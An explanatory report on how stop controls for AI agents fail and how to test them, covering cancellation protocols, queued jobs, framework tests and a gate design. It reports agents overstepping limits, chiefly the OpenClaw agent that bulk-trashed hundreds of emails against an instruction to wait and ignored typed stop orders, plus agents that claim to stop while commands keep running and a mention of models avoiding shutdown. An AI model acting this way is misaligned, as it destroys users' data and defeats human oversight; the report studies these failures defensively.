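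Products built on A2A have the same weak guarantee about cancellation. *rpk ai agent a2a task cancel*, which documents a command from the data company Redpanda for cancelling an agent's task, calls the cancellation cooperative. If the agent has already finished, the command returns the task's final state unchanged. Google Cloud's *Method* tells developers to expect no more updates about a cancelled task, if the agent supports cancelling. This guarantee covers only updates, so a hotel could still take a payment without one being sent.

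### Why cancellation is cooperative

Part of this weakness has a good reason. In *cooperative cancellation*, one program requests a stop, and the program doing the work stops at the next safe point. Killing the work immediately instead can leave a worse mess than letting it finish.

Suppose the payment tool charges the card, saves the booking number and then returns the result to the agent. If something kills the tool just after the charge, the user has paid for a room, the agent has no booking number, and a later attempt may charge the card again. Letting the tool finish might take another second and would leave a booking the user can cancel as usual. Similarly, a program killed while saving a document can leave an incomplete file that won't open.

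There is also a practical reason. One company's app cannot kill a process on another company's server, so it can only send a request.

The argument for a safe point applies only to work that has begun. Anduril, a defence technology company, makes this distinction in its system for assigning tasks to agents. According to Anduril's *Cancel task*, the system immediately cancels any task it hasn't yet sent to an agent. Otherwise, it forwards the cancellation to the agent, which determines whether the task can still be cancelled. If it can't, the agent must reject the request and explain why. An agent product could likewise discard waiting emails at once and let the one being sent reach a safe point.

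A cooperative stop fails when the program can't or won't stop itself. A tool stuck waiting for a reply may never reach its next safe point, and an agent that is deleting the wrong folder does more damage the longer it runs. A cooperative stop therefore needs a time limit, after which the software ends the process by force and treats the outcome of any unfinished action as unknown. The limit can vary with the tool. The software can kill a file search immediately because a search changes nothing, but it should wait longer for a payment.

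### Child processes and helper agents

A single tool call can start other programs, as when an agent runs a script that launches a test server. On Mac and Linux, ending a program doesn't by default end the programs it started, so the software that runs the agent's commands has to put them in a group and end the whole group. Some programs leave their group, so running everything in a *container*, a closed-off environment that the operator can shut down as a whole, is more reliable.

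Helper agents run their own loops, perhaps on other computers, and a stop has to reach each loop. OpenAI's Agents API reports helper agents' turns separately from the main agent's turn. The sample code in its events guide closes the stream as soon as the main agent's turn ends or the user cancels it. That is reasonable for displaying an answer, but an app that copied the code could miss anything a helper did after the stream closed. After a stop, the app should keep reading events until every helper has ended too.

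Stopping the agent that made a mistake may not be enough, because other agents may already have used its output. Zhan, Forough and colleagues (2026), in *AIRLOCK*, built a smart-home system in which a planning agent gives a device schedule to an assistant that controls a desk lamp. Once the assistant has read a schedule that contains an error, blocking the planner doesn't prevent the wrong lamp commands. The same would be true of the trip if the helper agent already had the wrong dates.

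Emptying the queue of waiting actions doesn't solve this either. In the tests, a timely response could still have prevented 76 harmful actions, but the agents had issued only one of them when the alarm went off. The other 75 would come from work the agents hadn't started yet, so the system has to halt the agents that read the bad information and cancel any waiting commands.

Stopping everything is the simplest remedy, and it is probably the right one for one person's trip. It is more disruptive when agents share work. In the smart home, stopping the whole team protected the lamp but also shut down the assistant, which was answering other questions. AIRLOCK instead records which agent read what and halts only the branches that the error reached. It can do this only for information that passes through its own records.

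### Queued and scheduled jobs

A queued job waits in storage until a separate program, called a *worker*, picks it up. The job no longer depends on the agent, so ending the agent's loop has no effect on it. To cancel the job, the stop control has to remove it from storage or prevent the worker from running it.

*Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) gives an example close to the hotel booking. An agent puts a message in a queue and makes a reservation with an outside provider. The operator then cancels the task and receives a successful response, revokes the agent's access token (the digital pass it uses to sign in), and sees that the agent's process has exited. All three signs are accurate, but a worker can still pick up the queued message and turn the reservation into a completed transaction.

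Killing the worker would prevent this, but the worker may also be handling other people's jobs. Software that labels each job with the run that created it can reject the stopped run's jobs and leave the others alone.

Zhu and Wang propose checking those labels at the last moment. When the user presses stop, the system first marks the run as ended, so that nobody can issue new permissions for it. Each tool that can perform an action then applies a *fence*, a check that rejects any action relying on the ended run. In their tests, fences blocked late actions that cancellation alone let through.

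A fence alone can't block an action if the user presses stop after the tool has checked that the run is active but before it acts. The mail tool, for example, would still send the email because it had already passed the check. Zhan and colleagues prevent this with a lock, which only one operation can hold at a time. Committing an action and applying a stop both require the lock, so either the system records the action as committed before the stop takes effect, or the stop blocks it.

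Scheduled jobs are harder to judge because the user may still want them. OpenAI's Agents API lets developers schedule automations that run later or repeatedly, either in a new session or in an existing conversation. Cancelling the current turn applies to current work, so a reminder set up this way would presumably still run tomorrow. In the travel example, the user would want the reminder gone because its dates are wrong, but someone who stops an agent because it is slow may be relying on the reminder. Suspending scheduled jobs and asking the user about each one is safer than silently keeping or deleting them.

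### Outside services and committed actions

The hotel, the airline and the mail company control their own systems, so an app can cancel an action there only if the company offers a way to do it. Disconnecting the agent's account may not stop the hotel payment because, as Zhu and Wang point out, a service that has already accepted an operation may not check the access token again before completing it.

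This limits what an app can truthfully report. Zhu and Wang's system has three possible results: the run can cause no further actions, it still can, or there isn't enough evidence to tell. The system treats a timeout as insufficient evidence, never as success. If an outside service offers no way to block an operation, look up its status or confirm that it has expired, the system cannot include that service in a finding that everything has stopped.

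The flight is past its commit point, so pressing stop no longer affects it. Getting the money back takes a new action, such as cancelling with the airline.

### The trip under a weak stop and a strong one

A weak implementation ends the text and the main agent's loop and then displays "Stopped". A strong one also deals with everything that the run started. The order of its steps matters:

1. Mark the run as ended, and have every tool check for this before it acts.
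2. End the main loop, the helper agents' loops and any programs they started, letting actions under way reach a safe point first.
3. Remove the run's waiting jobs from the queues and suspend its scheduled ones.
4. Cancel in-flight actions where the outside service allows it, and wait a limited time for the results of the others.
5. Report what happened to each action.

If the software emptied the queues first, a helper agent that was still running could then add a new job. Marking the run as ended before anything else prevents that job from doing harm.

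| Item when the user presses stop | Weak implementation | Strong implementation |
|---|---|---|
| Flight, already booked | It stays booked, and the app may not mention it | It stays booked, and the app shows the booking number |
| Hotel payment, being submitted | The app stops waiting, the payment may go through, and the app ignores the confirmation | The app cancels the payment if the hotel still allows it, and otherwise waits and reports it as paid, not paid or unknown |
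| Helper agent, emailing colleagues | It keeps emailing the wrong dates | It sends no new emails; one already being sent may still go out, and the app lists who received one |
| Reminder, scheduled for tomorrow | It goes off with the wrong dates | The app suspends it and asks whether to keep it |

The strong stop prevents further mistakes with the emails and the reminder. Its main advantage for the flight and the hotel payment is that the user learns which bookings to sort out, but it doesn't guarantee a better outcome for either.

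The strong version also takes longer. The weak version can display "Stopped" almost immediately, while the strong one should display "Stopping" until it can provide the *barrier* that *Stop Means Stop* requires. A barrier guarantees that no further side effects will occur once the app has reported the stop. If the hotel never replies, the app can't guarantee this for the whole trip. It can report that the agent will start nothing new and that the hotel payment is unresolved, so that the user knows to contact the hotel before booking another room.

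## Choosing between the button, a typed message and ending the process

A stop button signals the software that runs the agent, and that software can halt the run without involving the model. A typed "stop" is usually just another message. The software has to pass it to the model, which then has to interpret it correctly and stop. Users easily miss this difference because the button and the text box are often next to each other.

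A typed message may also have to wait, because a model takes in new text only when the software queries it. OpenClaw, which runs on the user's own computer, has several settings for messages that arrive during a run. According to OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run*, the default, "steer", delivers a message "at the next model boundary", the next time the software queries the model. "Followup" and "collect" hold messages until the run ends. With "interrupt", any new message aborts the run and starts a new one.

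If an agent is deleting 500 emails in batches and the user types "keep the ones from my bank", the model receives the message after the current batch under the default setting. With "followup", the model receives it only after all 500 emails have been deleted. With "interrupt", any message stops the deletion, even a question about progress.

Since OpenClaw's *v2026.9.2* (2026), users of some OpenAI models can send the agent a correction without waiting for the model to finish its response. A long-running command could still delay the correction.

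Many products also have a *reserved stop command*, which the user types like a message but the software intercepts before it reaches the model, so it works like a button. In Claude Tag, which people use by mentioning Claude in a chat thread, a few exact words beginning with an exclamation mark run a fixed action instead of starting a normal turn, according to Anthropic's *Commands Claude Tag understands*. The user has to type the exact wording, which is hard in an emergency.

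### The OpenClaw inbox incident

In February 2026, Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, let OpenClaw work on her real email. It had worked well during weeks of testing on what she called a toy inbox. Her own posts are the best source for what happened next, and the programmer Simon Willison (2026) reproduced them along with a description of her screenshot.

The agent was running on a Mac mini, and Yue was messaging it from her phone. She told it to check the real inbox too and suggest what to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to." But the real inbox was so large that OpenClaw had to compact the conversation, replacing older parts with a summary. By Yue's account, her instruction to wait was lost in the process.

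Her explanation is plausible, but no one has independently confirmed it. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, before the incident she had deleted all the "be proactive" instructions she could find in the agent's files. She told a commenter that she might have missed one, so the agent may have been following a leftover instruction.

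The agent then began clearing out the inbox without asking. At 6:00 pm Yue asked what it was doing. Over the next three minutes she sent "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent kept issuing commands, including one labelled "Nuclear option", which was meant to trash everything older than February 15 that wasn't on its keep list. Yue ran to the Mac mini and killed all the agent's processes.

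Afterwards Yue asked whether the agent remembered her instruction. It replied, "Yes, I remember. And I violated it," according to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*. This reply does not rule out the explanation that compaction had removed the instruction, because Yue's question repeated the instruction and the model could have agreed without having any record of it.

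Accounts also differ on how the deleting ended. *Meta head Summer Yue loses 200+ emails to rogue OpenClaw agent* (Çıtak, 2026) reports that the agent recognised its error, wrote itself a new rule and then stopped. Yue told the agent that she couldn't get it to stop until she killed the processes. Her account is more credible because she was there.

It isn't clear whether the model received her messages during the run. The screenshot shows several new commands after her first message, so the software had probably queried the model more than once in those three minutes. Either the software was holding her messages back, or the model received them and carried on. In both cases, her orders to stop, like her instruction to ask first, were text that worked only if the model received and followed it.

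### Which words stop OpenClaw

Commenters told Yue that OpenClaw has a plain "stop" built into its code, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*. OpenClaw's code change *fix(auto-reply): expand standalone stop phrases* confirms this and includes the old list of six words: stop, esc, abort, wait, exit and interrupt. If the whole message was one of these words, or the command "/stop", the software itself aborted the run. None of Yue's messages matched. This probably explains why they didn't stop the agent, but it isn't certain because she doesn't appear to have said which version she was using.

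The developers expanded the list of stop phrases within days. In the notes for version 2026.2.24, OpenClaw (2026) announced more phrases, equivalents in other languages and support for punctuation at the end of a message. The notes don't mention Yue, but their example is "STOP OPENCLAW!!!".

| The user's whole message | Before the change | Now |
|---|---|---|
| stop | Stops the run | Stops the run |
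| Stop! | Treated as an ordinary message | Stops the run |
| STOP OPENCLAW | Treated as an ordinary message | Stops the run |
| Do not do that | Treated as an ordinary message | Stops the run |
| wait | Stops the run | No longer on the documented list |
| Stop deleting my emails | Treated as an ordinary message | Not on the documented list |

All three of Yue's orders would now work. The last row is more worrying, because a frightened user is quite likely to name what they want stopped, and that extra detail turns the command back into an ordinary message.

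Matching the whole message keeps an instruction like "don't stop until the tests pass" from ending the run, which would happen if the software reacted to the word "stop" anywhere. "Do not do that" could be an order to halt or an ordinary correction. The developers first wrote a test confirming that the phrase would not stop the agent, then made it a stop phrase in the release.

Stop commands also vary between versions and screens. An undated earlier version of the documentation, *docs(faq): add stop/cancel task + Codex subscription auth sections*, lists "/abort" as a way to stop a task. The tests in the February code check that "/abort" does not count as a stop request in chat, but the how-to site All Things How recommends it for OpenClaw's terminal interface. "/stop" appears in both the earlier documentation and the February code, so it is the safer command to memorise.

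The command has limits even when worded correctly. In the February version, it aborts the current run, clears the session's queued messages and stops any helper agents the run started. According to OpenClaw's current documentation, users should ask the agent to kill any processes it has left running in the background, so they must again rely on the model.

Other products let users choose which words stop the agent. GoClaw, a smaller agent project, has a "panic stop" that responds to "STOP" by default, and users can add words such as "CANCEL" or "HALT", which helps people who would instinctively type something else. The limitations listed in GoClaw's *Panic Stop* include network requests that the agent has already sent.

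### How many emails the agent removed

The best available figure for the emails affected is "hundreds". The agent told Yue that it had "bulk-trashed and archived hundreds of emails". Windows Central gives the same figure, as does the OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent*, an entry whose text is labelled "AI generated".

Other accounts are less well supported. Çıtak writes that Yue reported more than 200, but that number appears in none of her posts that these accounts quote. IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* describes thousands of messages vanishing. Ahmed (2026), in *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*, reports that Kate Crawford, a research professor, told a conference audience that the agent had deleted the "entire inbox". That is probably wrong, because the commands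 in the screenshot targeted old emails and the agent was keeping a list of ones to spare. The summary in AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) understates the deletion, saying only that the agent "attempted to delete emails".

An agent's description of its own actions is weak evidence too. TechCrunch said in *A Meta AI security researcher said an OpenClaw agent ran amok* that it could not independently verify what happened to the inbox. Counting the emails in the trash would have settled the question, but Yue doesn't seem to have published a count.

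Yue could probably have recovered all of the emails. The commands used a Gmail tool, and archiving an email in Gmail only removes it from the inbox. Users can restore trashed emails themselves for up to 30 days, according to Google's *Restore a user's permanently deleted email*. Emptying the trash sooner would have made the loss permanent, but none of these accounts describes the agent doing that or mentions whether Yue restored anything.

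This makes the incident less destructive than most headlines suggest. It is still good evidence about stopping, because Yue's stop messages failed whether or not she permanently lost any emails.

### When a running command blocks the message

One user of Antigravity, Google's coding environment, reported typing a request to stop while the agent was running a command. The software held the message and displayed "Executor has not processed the previous input yet", according to Ihza_Fikri_Zaki_Karu, in *[Antigravity IDE / Agent Execution] Unable to cancel/interrupt ongoing agent execution*. The stuck command therefore blocked any typed request to stop it, and the user could not find a working stop button either.

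The reply on Google's forum advised closing and restarting the whole application, which would kill the command and any other programs it had started. The user could instead wait for a 30-second time limit to expire. If neither worked, the reply advised deleting the folder where Antigravity stores its record of the agent's steps. That might free the agent, but it would also destroy information the user might need to work out what the agent had done.

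Joseph_Skinner had complained earlier on the forum, in *AI collaboration needs to be updated*, that the agent ignored messages while it was coding or using the browser. The reply called this "Execution Lock" and said that the model "prioritizes finishing" a series of tool calls before returning to the chat. This makes it sound as though the model had seen the message and put it off. In the first case, at least, the on-screen warning suggests that the software was holding back the message, so rewording it would not have helped.

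The second reply recommended the stop button or a menu command called "Restart Agent Service". It also suggested a setting that makes the agent wait for approval before each action. Requiring approval is slower, but the user doesn't have to rush to stop the agent before it acts.

Restarting works only if it restarts the program running the task. In another post on the forum, *Bug Report*, a user with a stuck task restarted the interface, which made no difference. The user suspected that an earlier task was still running in the background. If so, the user had restarted only the window that displayed the task.

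These are a few user complaints, and Google may have fixed the faults since. They show that a chat box can accept typing even when the agent isn't processing messages, but not how often this happens.

### How models respond to an interruption

The model may handle a message badly even when it receives it promptly. Two experiments have tested this, although neither used a plain order to stop.

Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, first released in October 2025, studied models that write out long reasoning before they answer. The researchers let each model solve maths and programming problems without interruption to measure how long its reasoning was. They then cut the reasoning off at points between 10% and 90% of that length and intervened in one of three ways:

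- A *hard interrupt* closed the reasoning, so that the model had to give its answer immediately.
- A *soft interrupt* asked the model to answer faster but let it continue reasoning.
- An *update* corrected the problem itself, for example by changing a number, so that a model which ignored it would get the answer wrong.

The main results cover three fairly small open models, Qwen3-8B, GPT-OSS-20B and Magistral-Small-1.2. The researchers couldn't test commercial models the same way because the companies' interfaces don't let anyone intervene partway through the reasoning.

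After an early hard interrupt on difficult problems, models sometimes wrote answers up to ten times longer than usual because they kept reasoning inside the answer. In programming tasks, they did this in code comments. The soft interrupt barely affected accuracy on easy problems but lowered it by up to 30% on hard ones, where models sometimes abandoned their reasoning almost immediately and gave a wrong answer.

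Updates caused the most trouble, with accuracy falling by up to 60% when they came late. The researchers attribute roughly 80% of these errors to "self-doubt", in which the model treated the update as possibly wrong and kept solving the original problem. GPT-OSS did this much less than the other models.

A short line confirming that the update came from the user, worded as if the model had written it, solved the problem on the two easier sets of maths questions but helped only partly on the harder tasks. The way software presents an interruption to the model can therefore matter a great deal, and users normally can't control it.

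The hard interrupt is less like a stop button than its name suggests, because the software kept the model running and required an answer from it. A stop button should make the software stop querying the model, so the model has no answer in which to continue its reasoning. This is a good argument for halting the loop rather than telling the model to wrap up.

In *When Users Change Their Mind*, Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026) tested agents on InterruptBench, their set of 165 tasks on five kinds of website, including shopping sites, maps and discussion forums. They gave each agent an incomplete or incorrect request. Once the agent had taken 60% as many steps as it had in an earlier run, they sent a message that added a requirement, corrected a mistake or withdrew a detail.

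When the message added a requirement, the best of the six models, Claude Opus 4.5, completed 91 of the 165 tasks, or 55%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 73 and Claude Haiku 4.5 completed 63. The weakest, Mistral Large 3, completed 36, or 22%. Most successes came within about ten actions of the message, and allowing more actions helped little.

These figures don't mean that Opus ignored 45% of the messages. Opus completed only 22 tasks in the comparison runs, where agents never received the extra information, so the messages did help. But the comparison doesn't show how many tasks Opus would have failed even with the full request from the start. All six models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

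In one example from the study, the agent was comparing walking and driving times to a university when the user specified a different starting point. In the failed run, the agent could acknowledge the message and still leave the old starting point in the map's form, so it reported times for the wrong journey. An agent that replies "Understood, stopping now" could likewise leave a command running, so checking the account or files it was changing is safer than trusting the reply.

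A plain "stop" is a simpler instruction than a correction, so models may well follow it more reliably. But what the model does to stop still depends on how it interprets the message. Gemini CLI, for example, responded to a typed "STOP" by reversing its edits without checking for unsaved work. Researchers have also studied whether some models act to avoid being shut down, which is a separate problem from messages waiting in a queue or software failing to pass them on.

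### Five ways to stop an agent

The best choice depends partly on where the user is. Yue could only send typed messages from her phone, and the control that worked was in another room.

| Method | Speed | Reach | What the user may lose | When to use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Button or key | Usually fast, though a running tool may take longer to end | The current run and whatever the product passes the stop on to | The result of the current step and, in some products, recent edits | First, if it is within reach |
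| Typed message | After the current step, or after the whole run if the message has to wait | Whatever the model decides to stop | Usually little | To change course when a delay would do no harm |
| Reserved stop command | About as fast as a button if the wording is exact | Much the same as the button | Much the same as with the button | When chat is the only control within reach |
| Ending the process | Immediate once the user reaches the computer | Everything the program is doing on that computer, but nothing it has started elsewhere | Unsaved work, other tasks in the same program and possibly the record of the last few steps | When the button or command fails |
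| Revoking the account's access | Slower, because the user has to find the setting | New requests to that account, including those from helper agents | The connection, including for other tasks that use it | When the user can't reach the computer, or before restarting the agent |

A typed message is the only one of the five that can include conditions. "Finish this email, then wait" is a sensible request if the emails are correct and the user only wants to review the rest, but a poor choice if the emails contain the wrong price.

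Ending the process is the most forceful way to stop an agent on the user's own computer, but it doesn't work for an agent running on a provider's servers, where closing the app may leave the agent running. The stop may not be permanent either. In OpenClaw's September release, some interrupted tasks resume after a restart, so a user who kills the agent and later starts it again could find it continuing the job they wanted to stop.

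OpenClaw users also need to end the right process. Sending "/stop" in a chat ends the agent's current work, while the command "openclaw gateway stop" shuts down the Gateway, the background program that the agent depends on. All Things How recommends running "openclaw gateway probe" afterwards to confirm that it has stopped. If the Gateway still responds, another copy may be running.

A user can also revoke the agent's access by changing a setting at the email provider or bank, which then refuses the agent's new requests. Unlike the other methods, this doesn't depend on the agent's software. Yue might have been able to do this from her phone if the agent was using a connection she could remove in her Google account. An operation the service has already accepted may still go through, and the agent keeps its access to every other account.

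### What to do when an agent is doing harm

1. Press the stop button or key. If only the chat is within reach, send the product's exact stop command as a message on its own. In OpenClaw that is "/stop" or "stop". Don't explain, and don't ask what the agent is doing.
2. Look at the inbox, folder or account that the agent is changing. If new changes are still appearing after a few seconds, don't send more messages.
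3. End the agent's process, or revoke its access to the account, whichever is quicker. If the agent is running on a computer nearby and its process is hard to find, turn the computer off or disconnect it from the internet.
4. Leave the agent off until its access to the affected account is gone, since the task may resume when it restarts.
5. Save the conversation and any logs, and note the time. Don't empty the trash or delete the agent's stored files, because they may be needed to find and repair what it changed.

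## Testing whether a stop control holds

An app can display "Stopped" while a tool it started is still working, and the protocols that carry stop requests mostly guarantee only an attempt to stop. To check the message, a tester has to record every action a run takes and compare the records with the time the app reported the stop. The independent researcher Sajjad Khan did this in *Stop Means Stop* for six open-source frameworks, the libraries developers use to build agents, and all six failed at least one test.

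### Four rules for a stop

Khan tested the frameworks against four rules:

1. While a run waits for a person's approval, no action that the approval covers takes effect.
2. A rejected action never takes effect.
3. When a run resumes after a pause, no action takes effect twice.
4. Once the app has received word of a cancellation or timeout, nothing more from that run takes effect.

Rule 4 is the barrier a strong stop has to provide. It applies only to commit points, so a mail tool may keep preparing an email after a stop as long as it never sends the email. The rules don't require a stop to be fast.

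No framework guarantees all four in writing. Khan inferred them from the controls' names and their descriptions in documentation and tutorials, so developers could reply that they never made these guarantees.

### Tiny workflows with no model

Each of Khan's basic tests is a tiny workflow of ordinary functions in which only the control under test varies. The tests don't use a model, because it might choose different steps each time, which would make a failure hard to trace. Instead of sending a real email or payment, a function adds one line to a log exactly at the commit point.

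Khan decided before each test what would count as a violation, so the result is either yes or no. In the approval test, for example, one branch of the workflow asks for approval while another adds a line to the log. If the line appears before anyone has decided on the request, the framework fails. Khan got the same results in at least three separate computing environments.

Tests like these can show that a fault exists and what causes it, but not how often it affects real users.

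| Framework and version | Another branch acts during an approval pause | Repeats an action on resuming | Action lands after a cancellation | Action lands after a timeout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph 1.2.7 | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the tool runs in a thread | Yes |
| LangGraph.js 1.4.7 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| LlamaIndex Workflows (core 0.14.23) | Yes | No | Yes, if the tool runs in a thread | No |
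| Microsoft Agent Framework 1.10.0 | Yes | No | Yes, if the tool runs in a thread | Yes |
| OpenAI Agents SDK 0.17.7 | Yes | No | Yes, if the tool runs in a thread | No |
| CrewAI 1.15.1 | Has no approval gate | Not tested | Yes, if the tool runs in a thread | The action lands first, and the timeout error follows |

**Approval pauses.** Suppose an agent handling a complaint wants to refund a customer and to email them that the money is on its way. The refund needs a manager's approval, and the two actions are on parallel branches. In all five frameworks that have an approval gate, the pause holds only the branch with the gate, so the email goes out while the manager is deciding. If the manager says no, the customer is already expecting a refund. (CrewAI asks for a person's feedback only after a tool has run.)

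Deciding faster doesn't help, because the email is sent before the framework returns control to anything that could deliver the decision. In one demonstration, a real web request reached its destination 512 milliseconds before a scripted rejection.

To find out which actions take effect while a workflow is paused for approval, Khan generated 1,000 random LangGraph workflows, each with one approval gate. LangGraph runs parallel branches in rounds. All 577 actions in the same round as the gate took effect during the pause. None of the 331 actions due in later rounds on other branches did, nor did any of the 363 that came after the gate on its own path. Developers can apply this result by placing every action that an approval should cover after the gate on the same path.

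When resumed, LangGraph restarts a paused step from its beginning, in both its Python and JavaScript versions. If the step sent an email and then asked for approval, granting approval sends the email again. The Microsoft, OpenAI and LlamaIndex frameworks record completed work and don't repeat it.

In all five Python frameworks, a tool running in a separate thread finished its action after the app had been told of the cancellation. Asynchronous tools stopped properly in the three Python frameworks where Khan tested them, but kept running in LangGraph.js because JavaScript has no way to interrupt that work from outside. A developer who rewrites a tool could therefore keep it from stopping when cancelled, even without changing the stop button.

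The frameworks differed most in how they handled timeouts. LangGraph and Microsoft's framework had no built-in time limit for a run, so Khan used the usual substitute of having the surrounding program stop waiting, and the action still went through afterwards. CrewAI kept the app waiting past the deadline, let the action happen and only then reported the timeout. OpenAI's framework rejects a time limit on an ordinary function. That is inconvenient, but the developer learns of the problem while building the tool rather than after a payment goes through past the deadline.

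### How often models trigger the approval fault

The approval fault matters only when a model requests a consequential action together with something else in one pass. Khan measured how often models do this on ten invented tasks, each with one consequential tool and two harmless lookups, and ran each task 100 times. GPT-4o had the highest overall rate, at 14% of the runs in which it used the consequential tool. The rate was 8% for Llama 3.3 70B, 4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 2% for Gemini 3.5 Flash and zero for DeepSeek V4-flash.

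These averages combine tasks with very different results. GPT-4o combined the requests in 75 of 100 runs of a cleanup task but never in a transfer task. Claude combined them in 34 runs of the transfer task.

Khan then connected four models to LangGraph and ran the three tasks most likely to cause trouble, 300 runs per model. The consequential action took effect during the approval pause in 215 of the 1,200 runs: 133 with GPT-4o, 56 with Llama, 26 with Claude and none with DeepSeek. The action took effect during the pause every time a model combined the requests.

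The figure of 215 doesn't measure how common the fault is in products, because Khan chose tasks that trigger it and put the approval on one branch and the consequential action on another. Judging by the random workflows, a product that places the approval directly before the refund would probably have held the refund and let only the lookups through. The live runs confirm that real models can trigger the fault in a workflow built like Khan's, but they don't show how many products are built that way.

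On tasks Khan hadn't written, the fault almost disappeared. In τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service conversations for a shop and an airline, GPT-4o and Claude made tool requests in 431 turns. They often looked up several things at once but usually made changes one at a time. None of the 71 turns that included a consequential action also included a harmless lookup. GPT-4o requested more than one consequential action in 9 of the 52 turns where it requested any, and Claude never did.

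A team that tests its stop control on everyday tasks might therefore never see the fault, and it would be relying on a model habit that varies with the task. When Khan gave GPT-4o five jobs that each called for two independent actions, such as deploying software and notifying a team, it requested both at once in all 500 runs. Such jobs aren't unusual. In τ-bench, the reference solutions for 45 of the 115 shop tasks and 15 of the 50 airline tasks require at least two changes. GPT-4o is also an old model, and a newer one may batch its actions more or less often.

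There is less evidence from real users. Khan found 13 public reports of these kinds of failure: 5 about approvals on parallel branches, 6 about work repeated after resuming, and 2 about cancellation. None describes an action that went through while someone was deciding whether to allow it. This may be rare, or users may not notice when it happens.

### Cancelled tasks that finish anyway

A status of "cancelled" can be just as misleading as a message on the screen. Nexilume Research's *Nexus* (2026), which describes a platform for running agents, tests this with a simple experiment. At each of a task's twelve stages, the *handler*, the developer's code that does the work, waited 200 milliseconds and added a record to a file. The researchers requested a cancellation once three records had appeared. The handler checked for a cancellation before each stage in half of the 24 runs and never checked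 in the other half.

All 12 handlers that checked for cancellation stopped after stage three. The 12 that didn't check completed all twelve stages, adding eight or nine records after the platform had responded to the cancellation. The platform recorded all 24 tasks as cancelled. It released the money it had reserved for each and charged nothing, so the bill didn't show that half of the tasks had finished.

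With the handlers that never checked, the final "cancelled" status arrived about 1.9 seconds after the platform's first response, roughly as long as the remaining stages took. An app that displayed "Stopped" at the first response would have been wrong. One that waited for the final status would probably have obeyed rule 4, since nothing took effect afterwards, but the stop would have prevented nothing. A test therefore has to count what starts after the user presses stop as well as what takes effect after the app reports the stop.

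In *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, Resham Joshi reports a related fault in Joshi's own desktop agent program. When Joshi pressed Ctrl-C, the usual keyboard shortcut for stopping a program, during a 30-second command, the agent program immediately reported "aborted before completion". In all three attempts, the command kept running and finished its work. Joshi's automated tests had correctly confirmed that no new tool starts after a stop, but this tool was already running when Joshi pressed Ctrl-C.

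### A gate outside the framework

Khan's remedy is a separate program called SoundGate, which decides whether each action may go ahead. Before a tool acts, it sends the gate the name of the run and a key that identifies the action. The gate can release, hold or refuse the action, and the tool acts only if the gate releases it.

The gate holds an action that needs approval until someone approves or rejects it. It blocks any action that a person has rejected, that it has already released, or that belongs to a cancelled run. If a forgotten thread resumes and tries to send an email after the user has cancelled the run, the gate blocks the email. Lookups don't pass through the gate, so the agent can keep reading while an action waits.

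When Khan repeated the 1,200 live runs with the gate in place, no action escaped. The gate also blocked the faults Khan had found in each of the six frameworks. In a small trial on τ-bench, it released all 20 legitimate changes the agent requested and added about a millisecond to each. The Python code that connects a tool to the gate is 22 lines long.

All of this depends on *complete mediation*, which means that every tool with side effects must check the gate before acting. If a developer forgets one tool, its actions go through unchecked and nobody receives a warning. Finding every such tool in a large product is probably harder than writing the 22 lines. Khan also tested operating-system rules under which a tool's process can connect only to the gate. A forgotten tool then fails with an error, which someone will notice. Tools that act through shared files need further restrictions.

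Even with complete mediation, a tool carries out an action slightly after the gate releases it. If the user presses stop just after the gate releases an email, the mail tool can still send it. The gate can't recall released actions, so the app has to wait for their results before it displays "Stopped".

A crash in that gap creates another problem, because the gate's record shows that it released the email but not whether the tool sent it. Refusing a second attempt may mean the email never goes out, while allowing one may send it twice. *Nexus* tests a crash at nearly this point, just after an outside service had completed a stage and before the agent had recorded it. Across six runs with no saved record of progress, the restarted agent repeated 18 stages. With a saved record, the platform paused and let the caller decide whether to retry, and retrying repeated one stage per run. No stages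 were repeated when the platform kept a record and the outside service recognised repeated requests.

Khan designed both the tests and the remedy, so independent support is useful. Zhu and Wang's fences provide some, since they rest on the same idea and also worked. Zhu and Wang's tests were small local simulations, but the action was always ready before anyone cancelled, so timing can't explain the results.

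### Bugs or design choices

Framework developers could reasonably reply to Khan that their software works as designed. Parallel branches exist so that one can continue while another waits, and pausing them all whenever one needs approval would make agents slower. Restarting a step from its beginning is a simple way to recover after an interruption. Khan also supports their case by arguing that a framework that runs actions in parallel and pauses only the branch with the gate can't prevent leaks unless something checks each action as it takes effect. A competent developer might deliberately leave out that check as a trade-off.

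The reply is strongest where the documentation describes the behaviour, as LangGraph's does for restarted steps. Temporal, a system for long-running workflows, documents that cancellation depends on the running code cooperating. Its documentation doesn't imply that waiting for approval in one branch pauses the others. Khan found that other branches can act during such a wait, and didn't count this as a broken promise.

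It is weaker for approval pauses in the agent frameworks. LangGraph's documentation describes the feature as a way to "pause graph execution at specific points and wait for external input", which sounds like a pause of the whole workflow. Khan found no framework documentation warning that other branches keep running during a pause. Khan calls these behaviours a mismatch between what people would expect and what happens, rather than bugs, and that seems right.

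The distinction matters less to a product team, because its users have never read LangGraph's documentation and see only a button and the word "Stopped". The team chose that word, and it can add a gate, wait longer before displaying the word, or choose a different one. The team is responsible for testing its own product, regardless of who is responsible for the framework's behaviour.

### A test plan for a product team

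The plan below combines these methods. The numbers are examples, and a team whose agent makes payments may want stricter ones.

1. **Build fake tools.** Each fake email, payment or file edit records when it starts, waits for a set time, and then adds a line to a shared log to stand for the commit point. Every line contains the time, the run, the action and the next number from a single counter.
2. **Log the stop as well.** The app adds a line when the user presses stop and another just before it displays "Stopped". Use the counter to decide what came first, because two events can share a millisecond, and use the times to measure delays.
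3. **Replace the model with a script.** The script requests the same actions every time, including several at once, which a real model might rarely do during testing.
4. **Press stop automatically at chosen moments.** Run each moment in the table below 300 times, varying the exact timing a little.
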